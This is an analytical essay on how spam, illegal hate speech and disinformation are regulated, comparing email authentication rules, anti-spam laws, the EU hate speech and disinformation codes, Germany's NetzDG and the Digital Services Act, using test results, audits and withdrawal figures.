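In 2022 Google began requiring some form of authentication for all mail to Gmail, and its *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* reports that unauthenticated mail then fell by 75%. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* cites Google figures showing that Gmail users were receiving 65% fewer unauthenticated messages by October 2024, a drop of 265 billion during the year. If Google measured both falls in the same way, less than a tenth of the original unauthenticated mail remains.

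These figures don't show how much spam disappeared, because the unauthenticated total falls both when a newsletter publisher sets up SPF and when a fraudster stops sending. The rules' effect on senders is easier to isolate. Red Sift's *2.3 million organizations embrace DMARC compliance* counted 2.32 million new adopters between February and mid-December 2024, and says the pace had more than doubled from the same period of 2023. The old pace would have produced fewer than 1.16 million, so the rules probably account for at least half. Red Sift sells DMARC services, but anyone can check the records it counted.

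Most senders did little beyond the minimum. Länge, Ballreich and colleagues (2026), in *From Matrix to Metrics*, scanned the 100,000 most popular domains every day from April to December 2025. The share with a DMARC record rose from 55.6% to 58.4%. In April, 51.2% of the valid records had settings under which receivers take no action against at least some forged mail, and only 26.7% required receivers to reject all of it. Google and Yahoo accept the weakest policy as a starting point, and about 89% of the domains did not change their settings during the study.

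A binding order achieved more than the mail companies' rules among the few organisations it covered. In 2017 the US government ordered its civilian agencies to adopt DMARC with a policy of rejection, and adoption rose from about 14% to over 91% within 18 months, according to *The Coverage Gap* (2026), a comparison of national e-mail security rules. The mail companies' rules, however, apply to bulk senders in any country who want their messages delivered.

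### Laws, prison and filters

The American CAN-SPAM Act, which took effect in January 2004, allowed unsolicited advertising as long as senders identified themselves honestly and stopped when a recipient asked. Few spammers complied. In random weekly samples of 10,000 spam messages, the filtering company MX Logic found that 0.54% complied in July 2004 and 7% that December, according to Internet News' *CAN-SPAM in Effect?*. InformationWeek's *Can-Spam Law 'Big Disappointment'* reported that compliance never reached 1% in 2006.

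The criminologist Alex Kigerl (2010) found in *An Empirical Assessment of the CAN SPAM Act* that the law had no observable effect on the amount of spam, including spam sent from the United States. Compliance with one of the three requirements he tested fell. A later study compared the monthly volume of 5.5 million messages received between 1998 and 2013 with prosecutions, fines and prison terms. The volume didn't visibly change when the Act took effect or when new rules followed in 2008. Imprisonment deterred spammers, but fines did not. Kigerl (2015) suggests in *Spammers should be given prison sentences under the CAN SPAM Act* that many spammers earn enough to treat fines as a business cost. These are correlations over time, so a botnet's collapse in the month of an arrest could distort them.

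Australia's Spam Act 2003 was stricter on paper because it required the recipient's consent. In 2006 the communications regulator also registered an industry code that obliged providers to offer spam filters and deal with complaints. This was co-regulation, but the regulator later proposed dropping the code, which suggests that it added little. There seems to be no Australian study comparable to Kigerl's. The spam rankings in the botnet studies are not a substitute, because they reflect infected computers more than the marketing companies the Act could best reach.

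Jaime Wagner, a former CGI.br board member, distinguished "bandit" spam, which criminals send through hijacked computers, from "naive" spam, which small businesses send after buying a list of addresses in the hope of sales. The distinction helps explain why these laws did so little. A law can correct a small business, which has a name and an address, but criminals ignore it unless the police find them.

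Filters did more than any of these measures to protect readers. In December 2005 the US Federal Trade Commission told Congress that spam had begun to decline, but conceded that better filtering might explain more of the decline than the law did (Mark, 2005, *FTC: CAN-SPAM Is Working*). By 2023 Gmail was blocking nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Even if all 265 billion unauthenticated messages that disappeared in 2024 were spam, they would equal less than 18 days of Gmail's blocking. But filters hide spam without stopping anyone from sending it. Kaspersky classed 45% of the world's e-mail as spam in 2025, only about two percentage points less than the year before.

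Some spammers have switched to methods that authentication doesn't stop. Kaspersky describes fraudsters who create a survey in Google Forms, put the scam in its description and enter the victims' addresses, so that Google's servers send the message.

### Large providers as lawmakers

Google and Yahoo wrote the 2024 rules, decide who has broken them and punish violators. Small senders can't bargain with companies that hold so many of their readers' mailboxes, and they can't retaliate, because few mail providers could realistically refuse mail from Gmail. A domain that sends about 5,000 messages to Gmail users in one day is permanently classed as a bulk sender. Operators of mailing lists have to add further technical headers. A bulk sender that breaks the rules can't ask Google for help with delivery problems until it complies. Spam Resource (2025), a blog on e-mail delivery, reported that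 Gmail rejections rose sharply in 2024 and that practices Gmail had tolerated for years were now causing trouble.

The companies can reply that the three standards are public and free to use, and that the strictest demands apply only above the threshold. Google also publishes its error codes and gives senders a page showing whether they comply. Small mail providers benefit too, because they can recognise authenticated senders more easily.

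This is a good defence of what the rules require, but a weaker one of how Google applies them. The Internet Watch Foundation eventually let a retired judge decide appeals against its blocking list, whereas a sender whom Gmail rejects can complain only to Google. A mistake by Gmail usually does less harm than one by the Foundation, because the sender can fix its settings or use another channel, but the harm may still be serious for a charity that loses touch with its donors.

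### Who gains from enforcing

Compliance with the rule on blocking port 25 has slipped, although it is easier to fix than authentication. *Don't allow your network to pollute the internet*, by Spamhaus, a leading blocklist operator, warns that the problem has returned on a larger scale than before. Many customers now share one internet address, and networks have neglected to block the port on these shared connections, so criminals use infected phones and other devices behind them to send spam. Spamhaus names AT&T, Virgin Media and Vodafone Germany among these networks.

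These companies are not obscure, and Spamhaus says the fix takes five minutes. But the harm from leaving the port open falls on the networks that receive the spam. The usual sanction also seems to have less effect than it did in Brazil, because most home users send mail through Gmail or a similar service and may never notice that other servers refuse mail sent directly from their connection.

Authentication spread faster because a few companies control access to a large share of the world's mailboxes, and each of them gains from rejecting bad mail. A provider that does so needs less filtering and keeps its users happier, even if no other provider follows. Bulk senders cannot do without those mailboxes, so they have to comply whether or not their competitors do.

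## The EU code of conduct on illegal hate speech

Social media companies have less reason than mail providers to police one another, since hate speech on one platform does not burden its rivals. The pressure to remove it comes mostly from governments, advertisers and the people it attacks. In May 2016 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, agreed on a code of conduct with Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter (now X) and YouTube. Outside groups have since tested the signatories' compliance in eight official rounds, and the EU has incorporated the code into its legal framework.

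### What the companies promised

The agreement followed the terrorist attacks in Brussels that March, according to Reason's *Facebook, Twitter, Google, and Microsoft Agree to Hate-Speech Code of Conduct*. Its three pages contained 12 commitments (Michalon 2025, *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech*). The most important was to review the majority of valid reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours and remove the posts where necessary. The companies checked a reported post against their own rules first, and against national law only if they needed to. They did not promise to remove any particular share of the reported posts.

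Illegal hate speech is narrower than offensive speech. EU countries must punish public incitement to violence or hatred against people because of their race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. The Commission gives "I hate you" as an example of a sentence that would not normally qualify.

Eight more services joined between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Commission's *The EU Code of conduct on countering illegal hate speech online*, which does not list the messaging service Telegram. Dailymotion, Instagram and Snapchat came first, followed by Jeuxvideo.com, TikTok and LinkedIn, and finally by Twitch and Viber. Michalon classes the code as co-regulation because the Commission helped negotiate it and designed the test. The Commission called it self-regulation, which is the better label for the years before 2025 because no public body could then penalise a company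 for breaking the code.

### How the test works

For about six weeks, civil society groups that specialise in hate speech look for posts they believe to be illegal and report them. They first use the reporting tool available to any user. If the company ignores the report, they send it again through a channel for "trusted flaggers", organisations whose reports the platform has promised to handle more quickly. They record how long the company took, whether it replied and whether it removed the post. The Commission combines the records and publishes the results.

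Twelve groups took part in the first round of testing, at the end of 2016, and 36 groups from 21 countries took part in the seventh, in early 2022. None of the botnet codes included such a test. EUbusiness' *Social media platforms improve action against hate speech* (2020) covers the first and fifth rounds, and the European Commission's *EU Code of Conduct against online hate speech* (2022) covers the later ones.

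| Results published | Reviewed within 24 hours | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 40% | 28% |
| 2020 | 90.4% | 71% |
| 2021 | 81% | – |
| 2022 | 64.4% | 63.6% |

When the 2020 results came out, Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the Commission, called the code a success story and said it was time for legislation that would bind all platforms equally. Two years later the Commission reported a slowdown. TikTok was the only company to review posts faster than before, and only YouTube removed a larger share than in the previous two rounds. The companies as a group were still keeping their promise to review a majority of notices within 24 hours, with about 14 points to spare at 64.4%.

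It is hard to say how much of the rise before 2020 the code caused. A German law also put pressure on the companies during those years, and it applied to the largest of them from 2018. The signatories changed between rounds, and three times as many groups were choosing the posts by the end.

### What a removal rate means

The removal rate measures the share of reported posts that the company took down, not how much hate speech people saw.

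The removal rate does not measure accuracy, because nobody knows how many of the reported posts were illegal. The Commission considered a rate between 70% and 80% satisfactory because it expected some reports to concern legal posts. Its reasoning appears in EUbusiness' *The Code of conduct on countering illegal hate speech online* (2019), which reprints the Commission's answers to common questions as updated in June 2020.

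Suppose the testers report 100 posts, 75 of which a court would find illegal. A company that removes 71 posts scores 71%, whether it deleted 71 illegal posts or all 25 legal posts and only 46 illegal ones. A company that deleted everything would score 100%. To tell these companies apart, someone would have to judge a sample of the posts against national law.

The Commission had some evidence that reviewers were looking at the posts they removed. Companies took down most calls for murder or violence, and a smaller share of posts that used degrading words or pictures. We would expect this difference from careful review, but it leaves the number of mistakes unknown.

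Review speed can also be a misleading measure, because a company could keep the 24-hour promise by rejecting every report at once. In 2025 the Slovak group digiQ found that TikTok took a median of half an hour to assess reports but left nearly 80% of the reported content online, including incitement to violence. INACH, an international network of groups that monitor online hate, reported the findings in *digiQ's 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report*.

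### Announced and unannounced tests

The Commission told the companies roughly when each test would take place, but not the exact dates, and defended this as transparency. A sudden rise in reports from the same organisations could also reveal that a test was under way. One participant told Michalon in 2019 that at the companies' European headquarters "No one takes sick leave or goes on holidays" during the test. A Commission official accepted that the companies probably knew they were being watched, but doubted that it changed how they handled reports.

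The groups that did the testing were sceptical too. Michalon asked them whether the results gave an accurate picture of the companies' usual conduct, and their average answer was 2.70 out of 5 in 2019 and 2.74 in 2022.

Several EU-funded projects then tested the companies outside the official testing period. In June 2020 the Commission reported that one project, using a very similar method, had found slightly to significantly lower removal rates at some companies. This was probably sCAN, led by the French anti-racism group Licra. Michalon used sCAN's data to compare the share of posts removed within 24 hours in the official tests and in the project's own tests. With few exceptions, the companies removed a larger share in the official tests. The clearest exception was Instagram, for which the samples were only in the tens.

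Further tests from 2021 gave a similar result, and the groups concluded that the companies "did mostly worse" than in the official round. These later comparisons are less reliable than sCAN's, because only five countries took part each time and results vary widely between countries. In a separate project, companies assessed 98% of the reports from Estonia and Slovakia but 2% of those from Romania, with between 48 and 122 reports per country. An unofficial test that included Romania would therefore show poor results whenever it was run.

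In 2023 INACH and 21 other groups began two years of continuous testing, so that companies could not prepare for a particular month. Most companies fell well short of the code's standard on average, in samples of 1,700 to 7,200 reports per platform. INACH's *Fact sheet No. 10* reports that Facebook and Instagram became more responsive in the final period, when another monitoring exercise was under way. That could be a coincidence, but together with sCAN's comparison it convincingly supports the testers' suspicion that companies do better when they know they are being tested. Continuous testing is a better measure of what users normally get than an announced test, which seems to measure what a company can do when it makes an effort.

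The Commission deserves credit for paying for checks that cast doubt on its own figures, but it cancelled the official rounds of 2023 and 2024 while negotiating a new code with the companies, and had INACH run unofficial ones instead. A member of one of the groups told Michalon that the Commission had not wanted to put extra pressure on the companies during the talks. Performance had dropped two rounds in a row, and because of the cancellations the public then got no official results between November 2022 and April 2026.

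Ordinary users may get much worse results than the testers. DigiQ found that companies removed over 85% of the illegal content it reported through channels for expert organisations, but Facebook took a median of 41 days to assess reports made through the ordinary tool. Spain's inclusion ministry monitors five platforms all year, and in December 2025 it recorded that they deleted 62% of the racist messages it reported. They deleted only 14% within 24 hours, and 38% after the ministry had reported the messages as a trusted flagger.

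### Germany's binding law

Germany tried a voluntary approach at about the same time and quickly gave it up. Its justice ministry formed a task force with Facebook, YouTube and Twitter, which promised to remove speech that was illegal under German law. The youth protection organisation jugendschutz.net tested the companies three times between April 2016 and February 2017, using much the same method that the Commission later adopted. In the last round, YouTube deleted 90% of the illegal posts that ordinary users reported, Facebook 39% and Twitter 1%. Facebook's rate had fallen since the previous summer. The justice minister, Heiko Maas, announced a law in spring 2017.

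Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) applied in full from January 2018. Platforms with more than two million users in Germany had to remove clearly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint, and other illegal posts usually within seven days. Companies that systematically failed to do so risked fines of up to €50 million. The platforms also had to publish regular reports on complaints.

*Germany's NetzDG* (2018), by William Echikson and Olivia Knodt, examined the companies' first reports under the law and did not find the excessive deletion that critics had expected the fines to cause. YouTube had removed 27% of the posts that people complained about under the law, Facebook 21% and Twitter 11%. It also suggests that companies were avoiding the law's full effect. Facebook received complaints about only 1,704 posts in six months, because its complaint form was hard to find and it handled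 most reports under its own rules instead. In 2019 the authorities fined Facebook €2 million for giving an incomplete count. The removal rates under the law are far below the 71% in the Commission's test, mainly, it seems, because anybody could complain under the law, while trained groups picked the posts for the test. The lower rates therefore don't show that the law was weaker than the code.

*The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2022) found that posts about refugees became less hateful after the law took effect. It also found that anti-refugee crimes fell more in towns with more far-right social media use, by about 1% for each standard deviation of use. The effect is small, and the estimate is valid only if the towns would otherwise have followed the same trend. But the study measured the harm itself, which the Commission's test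 has never done.

Germany repealed most of the law in 2024, when the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) replaced it.

### How a voluntary code became a benchmark

The European Commission's *Commission Opinion of 20.1.2025 on the assessment of the Code of conduct* (2025) acknowledges that some of the 2016 commitments inspired duties in the DSA. The DSA's preamble also refers to the code by name. Platforms of all sizes must now give users a way to report illegal content and must act on the reports, whether or not they signed the code.

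Article 45 of the Act requires the Commission and a board of national regulators to encourage voluntary codes. Both bodies assess whether a code has specific objectives and indicators of success and takes account of everyone affected. The signatories submitted a revised hate speech code in 2024, and the Commission and the board approved it on 20 January 2025. The disinformation code entered the same system later that year.

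Approval matters mainly for the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year they must assess the risks their services create, such as the spread of illegal content, and take effective measures against them. Under Article 35, taking part in a code can count as one of these measures. Under Article 37, an independent auditor paid by the platform must check each year whether the platform has kept its promises under the code and met its legal duties. According to Interface's *Soft Law, Hard Risks?* (2025), a platform has one month to act on the auditor's recommendations.

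A large platform may refuse to sign, but it must then show that it is dealing with the risk equally well in another way. If it can't, it faces proceedings and fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Griffin (2024), in *Codes of Conduct in the Digital Services Act*, concludes that codes are effectively mandatory for these companies. However, the Commission says that taking part in a code is not enough to presume compliance with the Act.

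Seven of the 12 signatories are in this group: Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube. The revised code is co-regulation for them. The other five, Dailymotion, Jeuxvideo.com, Microsoft's consumer services, Twitch and Viber, have signed the same text but are not subject to the yearly audits.

The system depends on the quality of the audits, but the think tank Interface pointed out in November 2025 that no standard method existed for auditing a code. KPMG (2026), which carries out such audits, reports that results under the Act are steadily improving but that content moderation and transparency reports remain difficult. The companies published another year's audits and risk assessments in late 2026, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026).

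### Half or two thirds

News reports differ on what the revised code requires. Euronews (2025) wrote that the companies had committed to reviewing at least two thirds of reports within 24 hours. According to the Commission's announcement, which EUbusiness reprinted, the companies would make their "best efforts" to do so.

Each signatory to the code undertakes to review the majority of reports from the official testers within 24 hours, and the code defines a majority as at least 50%. *Something Old, Something New*, an article by Mor and Shany, quotes a further commitment that signatories will "apply their best efforts to go beyond this target" and aim for at least 67%. Only the 50% target is binding, so a company that reaches 55% has kept its commitment. The Commission also used the 50% figure when it judged the first results.

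Mor and Shany note that the new aim corresponds to the rate of about 65% that companies had already reached in 2022. It is also far below the 90% they reached in 2020. The companies had most of a decade of experience when the new aim was set, yet they are still held only to their 2016 promise. A target this low would expose a collapse in performance but gives a company that already meets it little reason to improve.

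### The results of April 2026

The first test under the revised code ran from 3 November to 12 December 2025. Forty-one organisations from 24 countries sent 3,356 reports. The companies reviewed 57.7% of the reports within 24 hours and removed 60.6% of the reported content, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct* (2026). All 12 signatories agreed to take part, but only Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube received relevant reports.

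Szczepanski (2026), in *Online Hate Moderation*, compared these figures with those of 2022 and described a slight decline. The European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) warns against this comparison because the method had changed too much. Testers now report posts through the mechanism that the DSA requires, and companies can contest individual cases. The two sets of figures therefore don't show whether performance fell, rose or stayed the same.

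All the tested companies except X considered "a significant share" of cases to be disputed or errors. The Commission attributes a large number of the errors to testers using the wrong reporting channel. At TikTok, 241 of 362 reports counted as valid. Only 13 were disputed, and the two sides settled four of those while checking the data. At least 108 of the 121 excluded reports must therefore have dropped out for some other reason, which suggests that the reporting procedure was a bigger problem at TikTok than disagreement over the law.

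Such exclusions can change a company's score. TikTok reviewed 90.1% of valid ordinary-channel reports within 24 hours. The *Monitoring Report 2026* (2026) by INACH, which coordinated the testers, gives a figure of 77%. It covers just over 2,000 cases, so its cases also come from a different mix of groups.

| Platform | Reviewed within 24 hours | Removed after an ordinary report | Removed after a trusted report | Reporter received an answer |
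|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 82% | 39% | 17% | 87% |
| TikTok | 77% | 62% | 67% | 82% |
| Facebook | 72% | 60% | 36% | 95% |
| X | 55% | 53% | 53% | 59% |
| YouTube | 20% | 27% | – | 26% |

By INACH's count, YouTube was far below the 50% target, although the Commission said that the platforms had maintained their commitment. Both may be correct. INACH could count a review only when the company told the reporter about it. YouTube gave no sign of having assessed 74% of the reports, but it may have reviewed some of them without replying. The Commission may also have meant the platforms as a group, although the code commits each one separately.

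It is also odd that Facebook and Instagram removed less when trusted organisations reported a post, because the trusted channel usually worked better in earlier tests. Testers may still have used that channel mainly for posts the company had already declined to remove, which would be harder cases, but INACH also says that organisations used the channels in different ways.

INACH found considerably better results than in 2024. But the 2024 round was unofficial, and companies have tended to do better in official rounds, so the improvement may be partly because the later round was announced. Results didn't improve in every language. In Malta, companies removed none of the Maltese posts or videos that testers reported, even after the testers supplied translations.

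Testers also complained that X and YouTube sometimes blocked a post in one country and left it visible elsewhere, which the testers regard as less effective than removal. But definitions of illegal speech differ between countries, and blocking a post only where it is illegal keeps one country's law from determining what people in other countries can read.

### The free-speech objection

Civil liberties groups objected to the code from the start. EDRi and Access Now, two digital rights organisations, withdrew from the Commission's talks in 2016 because it had negotiated the text with the companies alone. The legal scholar Aleksandra Kuczerawy asked in 2017 whether the code was an example of "state interference by proxy". A government that wants to ban a post normally needs a law and must defend the ban in court, but if it persuades a company to delete the post under the company's own rules,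 no court has to review the deletion.

The Commission replied that the code concerns only speech that is already illegal, and that nobody can use it to make companies remove legal speech. Courts still decide what the law means. The Commission also argued that hate speech itself silences people. In a 2016 survey, 75% of those who followed or joined online debates had come across abuse, threats or hate speech aimed at journalists, and nearly half of these said it had put them off taking part.

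The point about silencing is a good reason to remove illegal speech, but not to remove it without safeguards. The claim that only illegal speech is at stake is weaker. Companies apply their own rules first, and these can be broader than the law, so a company that deletes a legal post doesn't break the code. Testers would not catch such deletions either, because they report only posts that they believe should come down. The Commission has also cited the 71% removal rate as evidence that companies respect free expression, but the example of the 100 posts shows that the same rate is compatible with many wrongful deletions.

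The DSA answers part of the objection. A platform must now give users reasons when it removes their posts, and they can complain to the company or take the dispute to an independent body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026 (Euronews, 2026). It reviewed 1,400 decisions to leave up posts that users had reported as hate speech, and overturned 70% of them. People mostly appeal when they think they have a strong case, so the 70% is not an error rate for all decisions, but it does suggest that platforms often leave up posts that break their own rules.

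These rights are useful only if people can find the complaint form. In December 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, committed under the DSA to make it simpler to report illegal content and appeal its moderation decisions, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

The Act makes codes close to compulsory for the largest platforms, and Griffin is concerned that contested rules about speech can therefore take effect through an informal text that no parliament has voted on. The new appeal rights do not remove this concern. Article 45 provides for civil society groups to help draft such codes, but when the companies and the Commission rewrote this one in 2023 and 2024, they again left out the groups that had been doing the testing.

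## The EU code on disinformation

The hate speech code dealt with posts that are crimes throughout the EU, but most disinformation, meaning false or misleading claims that people spread deliberately to deceive the public or make money, is lawful. The companies that signed the EU's code on disinformation therefore promised mainly to take steps other than removing it, such as keeping advertising away from it, labelling political advertisements, helping users check claims and giving data to researchers. They also report on their own performance, whereas outside groups test companies under the hate speech code.

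### Three versions

Companies and trade associations signed the first version of the code in 2018. In its French text, the *Code européen de bonnes pratiques contre la désinformation*, they acknowledged that they had a role in solving the problem. The European Commission (2021) called the code a major achievement and the first of its kind, but the Commission's 2020 assessment had found serious gaps. Companies applied the code unevenly across services and countries, the commitments did not cover enough, and there was no adequate way to monitor compliance. The Commission partly blamed these gaps on the limits of self-regulation.

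The Commission then told the signatories what it expected of a better code, and 34 organisations presented one in June 2022. It had 44 commitments, divided into 128 measures. Signatories had to describe what they had done under each commitment they accepted and supply figures, where possible for each country. The largest platforms reported every six months and everyone else once a year. The reports appeared on a public website, the Transparency Centre. A permanent task-force chaired by the Commission brought the signatories together with media regulators, researchers and the EU's diplomatic service.

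Each signatory chose which commitments to accept. The European Commission says it did not endorse the text, although it thought the code as a whole met its expectations.

In October 2024 the signatories asked the EU to recognise the code under the Digital Services Act (DSA), through the same procedure used for the hate speech code. The Commission and the board of national regulators agreed in February 2025, and the change took effect on 1 July (Hermanns 2025, *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice*). The DSA's yearly audits now cover the commitments that the largest platforms have accepted, which makes the code co-regulation for those companies, although any signatory may still withdraw.

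### One commitment in detail

Commitment 21 concerns tools that help users recognise disinformation. Botan and Meyer (2025), in *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation*, turned it into a checklist for judging the platforms' reports. A platform should name the fact-checkers it works with, the languages they cover and the labels it applies, and describe any studies of how warnings affect users. It should also report how many labels it applied, how many articles the fact-checkers published, how often users saw the fact-checks, and how that compares with views of the original posts.

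The last figure is the most useful. If users see a false video 2 million times and the fact-check 100,000 times, the ratio is 5%. A platform could label ten times as many posts as its rival and still have a lower ratio if most of its labels were on posts few people saw or were added after the posts had stopped spreading.

The reports for January to June 2024 contained little of this. Meta listed labels such as "False" and "Partly False", and 29 fact-checking partners in the EU, working in 23 languages. Almost its only evidence of an effect was a figure for how often people had stopped sharing a post. Google gave total views of its fact-check panels, but no ratio for its search engine. Microsoft mentioned AI detection and NewsGuard, a commercial service that rates news sites, but gave no figures.

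TikTok reported how often users cancelled a share after seeing a warning label. This is closer to an outcome measure than a count of labels, but some users would have cancelled anyway. If 30 in 100 users cancel after seeing the label and 20 in 100 cancel without it, the label accounts for only 10 of the 30 cancellations. A platform can measure this difference by showing the label to a random half of its users. Google reported running experiments of this type on its fact-check panels.

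### Grading the companies' reports

Botan and Meyer's study for the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network of researchers and fact-checkers, is the fullest evaluation of the 2022 code. It covered seven services from four companies and eight of the 44 commitments. For each service, two reviewers separately completed a checklist, compared their answers and, where they could, checked the company's claims against other sources.

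| Commitment | Meta | Microsoft | Google | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17: Media literacy | Partial | Low | Partial | High |
| 21: Tools to recognise disinformation | Partial | Low | Partial | Partial |
| 26: Data for researchers | Partial | Low | Partial | High |
| 27: Rules for access to sensitive data | Low | Low | Low | Partial |
| 28: Cooperation with researchers | Partial | Low | Partial | Partial |
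| 30: Cooperation with fact-checkers | Partial | Low | High | Partial |
| 31: Use of fact-checks in the service | Partial | Low | High | Partial |
| 32: Information for fact-checkers | Low | Low | Low | Partial |

Only four of the 32 ratings are high, and one of those is doubtful. TikTok's media literacy work gets a high rating in the study's summary but a partial one in the chapter on that commitment, where the reviewers' notes about minimal engagement data fit the lower rating better.

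The reviewers also rated compliance only by whether a report was complete and whether outsiders could verify it, so a company that did a lot but described it badly would score low. Botan and Meyer add that Microsoft's results should be read in light of the lower risks on its services. But a company that agreed to report figures and leaves them out is breaking the code, whatever it does in private.

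EDMO surveyed 91 experts from 25 countries between December 2024 and February 2025 to judge whether the work was useful. They rated Meta's support for researchers as excellent, Google's as good, TikTok's as poor and Microsoft's as very poor. These are opinions from small groups, with only 21 valid responses on media literacy, and many respondents had dealings with the companies they were rating. Of the 103 collaborations they listed, 63 were with Facebook or Instagram and one was with LinkedIn. Fact-checkers whom Meta pays may hesitate to criticise it, or may criticise it to get better terms. During the survey, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, which probably affected the answers too.

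Botan and Meyer conclude that the code could remain "performative rather than impactful" without stronger enforcement. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network had reached a similar view in *Fact-checking and related Risk-Mitigation Measures for Disinformation* (2024). It reviewed the services one by one and found that most platforms could not show that they were carrying out their fact-checking commitments effectively.

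EDMO's national and regional branches have since begun their own monitoring. The French branch, DE FACTO, published *Annual report on compliance with the Code of Practice against Disinformation*, an overview of how the major platforms applied the code between September 2024 and June 2025. *Annual report on monitoring activities of the Code of Practice of Disinformation*, by Moreno Castro, Paisana and colleagues, covered only media literacy in Spain and Portugal. The Central European branch, CEDMO, looked at data access and fact-checking in Czechia, Slovakia and Poland, and its *First report on the hub activity* draws on 18 experts from the region. National monitoring is valuable because the platforms publish so few figures for individual countries. But the branches examine different commitments over different periods, so their reports can't be combined to show whether a platform is improving.

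### Companies drop commitments

Twitter, now X, left the code in 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company. The other large platforms stayed but reduced their commitments. In January 2025 the Commission published lists of the measures each service would accept once the code gained legal weight. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* compares them with the 2022 lists. The organisation, itself a signatory, counts 132 possible measures and treats each service separately. The table totals its figures for each company.

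| Company | Services counted | Measures accepted in 2022 | Measures accepted in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Bing, LinkedIn, advertising | 223 | 101 | −55% |
| TikTok | TikTok | 114 | 72 | −37% |
| Google | Search, YouTube, advertising | 216 | 155 | −28% |
| Meta | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger | 292 | 253 | −13% |
| All | 11 services | 845 | 581 | −31% |

The average service went from about 77 measures to 53, a drop of 31%. Of those 53, 28 concern the running of the code itself, such as reporting, the website and the task-force. Without measures of this kind, the average fell from 44.5 to 24.8, a drop of 44%, so the 31% figure understates how far the companies retreated from work on disinformation itself.

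Some of the retreat matters less than the total suggests. Microsoft accounts for almost half of the measures dropped, and without it the fall would be 23%. Measures on political advertising make up about a fifth of the decline. Google, Microsoft and TikTok said these no longer applied because the companies banned, or were about to ban, political advertisements. Democracy Reporting International replies that a ban also needs enforcing, and that political actors got round TikTok's ban during the Romanian elections. That is a good argument for keeping the reporting duties, though a company that sells no political advertising has little need for rules on labelling it.

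The cuts to fact-checking are harder to excuse. Google and Microsoft dropped every measure on it. Google called them neither "relevant, pertinent, nor practicable", and said it had other tools that let users judge accuracy. Microsoft's LinkedIn said the measures were out of proportion to its risks, but in its 2024 risk assessment it had rated the risk from election misinformation as high and listed outside fact-checkers among its safeguards. All the platforms also withdrew from Commitment 27, under which they would have funded an independent body to vet researchers seeking sensitive data. EDMO had already begun setting one up.

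EFCSN's *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025) accuses some platforms of formally abandoning commitments that they had ignored for years, while still presenting themselves as signatories. This fits Microsoft, which had low ratings throughout the EDMO study, but not Google, whose work with fact-checkers had earned two of the study's four high ratings. According to EFCSN (2025), Google announced in June 2025, five months after its withdrawal became public, that it would stop showing fact-check summaries in search results.

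Meta kept most of its fact-checking measures but reserved the right to reconsider, because it planned to replace fact-checkers in the United States with Community Notes, a system in which users write and rate comments on misleading posts. TikTok said it would keep its remaining fact-checking measures only if other signatories with similar services did the same, so it could drop them if Meta did. This is the problem in the three-firm example, where a company complies only if it expects its competitors to comply. EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) reported that by September 2026 Meta was expanding Community Notes and the expansion was coming under scrutiny.

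### The price of staying and of leaving

The companies withdrew shortly before their promises became subject to audit. If carrying out one commitment would have cost a platform €2 million a year, the platform could sign it under the voluntary code and do almost nothing. Nobody could fine it for that, and it avoided the bad press of withdrawing openly.

Say the yearly audit under the DSA costs the platform another €1 million, and a negative finding forces it to do the work after all. Keeping the commitment now costs €3 million, even for a platform that had planned to ignore it. If the platform drops the commitment, it pays nothing unless the Commission objects. Suppose an objection would cost it €10 million in legal work, fines and new measures. Dropping the commitment then has a lower expected cost if the platform thinks the chance of an objection is below 30%.

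Recognition also made leaving harder, because a large platform outside a recognised code has to justify its absence. For example, Stephan Mündges of the EFCSN says in *The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation* (Jahangir, 2025) that if Meta replaced its European fact-checkers with Community Notes, it would have to show that the notes work. But a company can choose its commitments one by one, so it can drop the inconvenient ones and remain a signatory. Legal weight therefore makes empty promises riskier, but it leads companies to keep their promises only if they expect someone to challenge a withdrawal.

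There is some direct evidence that the audits influenced the companies. LinkedIn cited "auditing challenges" as a reason for leaving measures on media literacy and safe design, and complained that these terms were too vague. Democracy Reporting International finds the argument weak, because the code is more specific than the DSA and supplies indicators, such as the number of times users saw a media literacy tool. It is right about the indicators, since an auditor can easily check whether a platform published that number. It is much harder to audit whether the platform did enough, because the code sets no target and Mündges says the DSA gives companies room to choose their own benchmarks.

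Politics is the other likely cause. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced the end of the company's fact-checking in the United States on 7 January 2025, two weeks before the new lists appeared and shortly before a US administration hostile to European platform rules took office. The two explanations are compatible, since a company that expects Washington's support has less reason to fear the Commission.

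The Commission's priorities since then have given the companies little reason to think they misjudged the risk. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026) reports that the Commission's enforcement of the DSA in 2026 has centred on children's safety and addictive design. The November edition of EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) describes the Commission's enforcement as understaffed.

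### What the EU fined X for

X remained subject to the DSA after leaving the code. In December 2025 the Commission fined it €120 million, the first penalty under the Act, after a two-year investigation. X let anyone buy its blue checkmark, which had once shown that the platform had verified who owned an account. Regulators called this a deceptive design that could expose users to scams and manipulation. The Commission also found that X's public archive of advertisements lacked information researchers needed, and that X obstructed researchers' access to public data.

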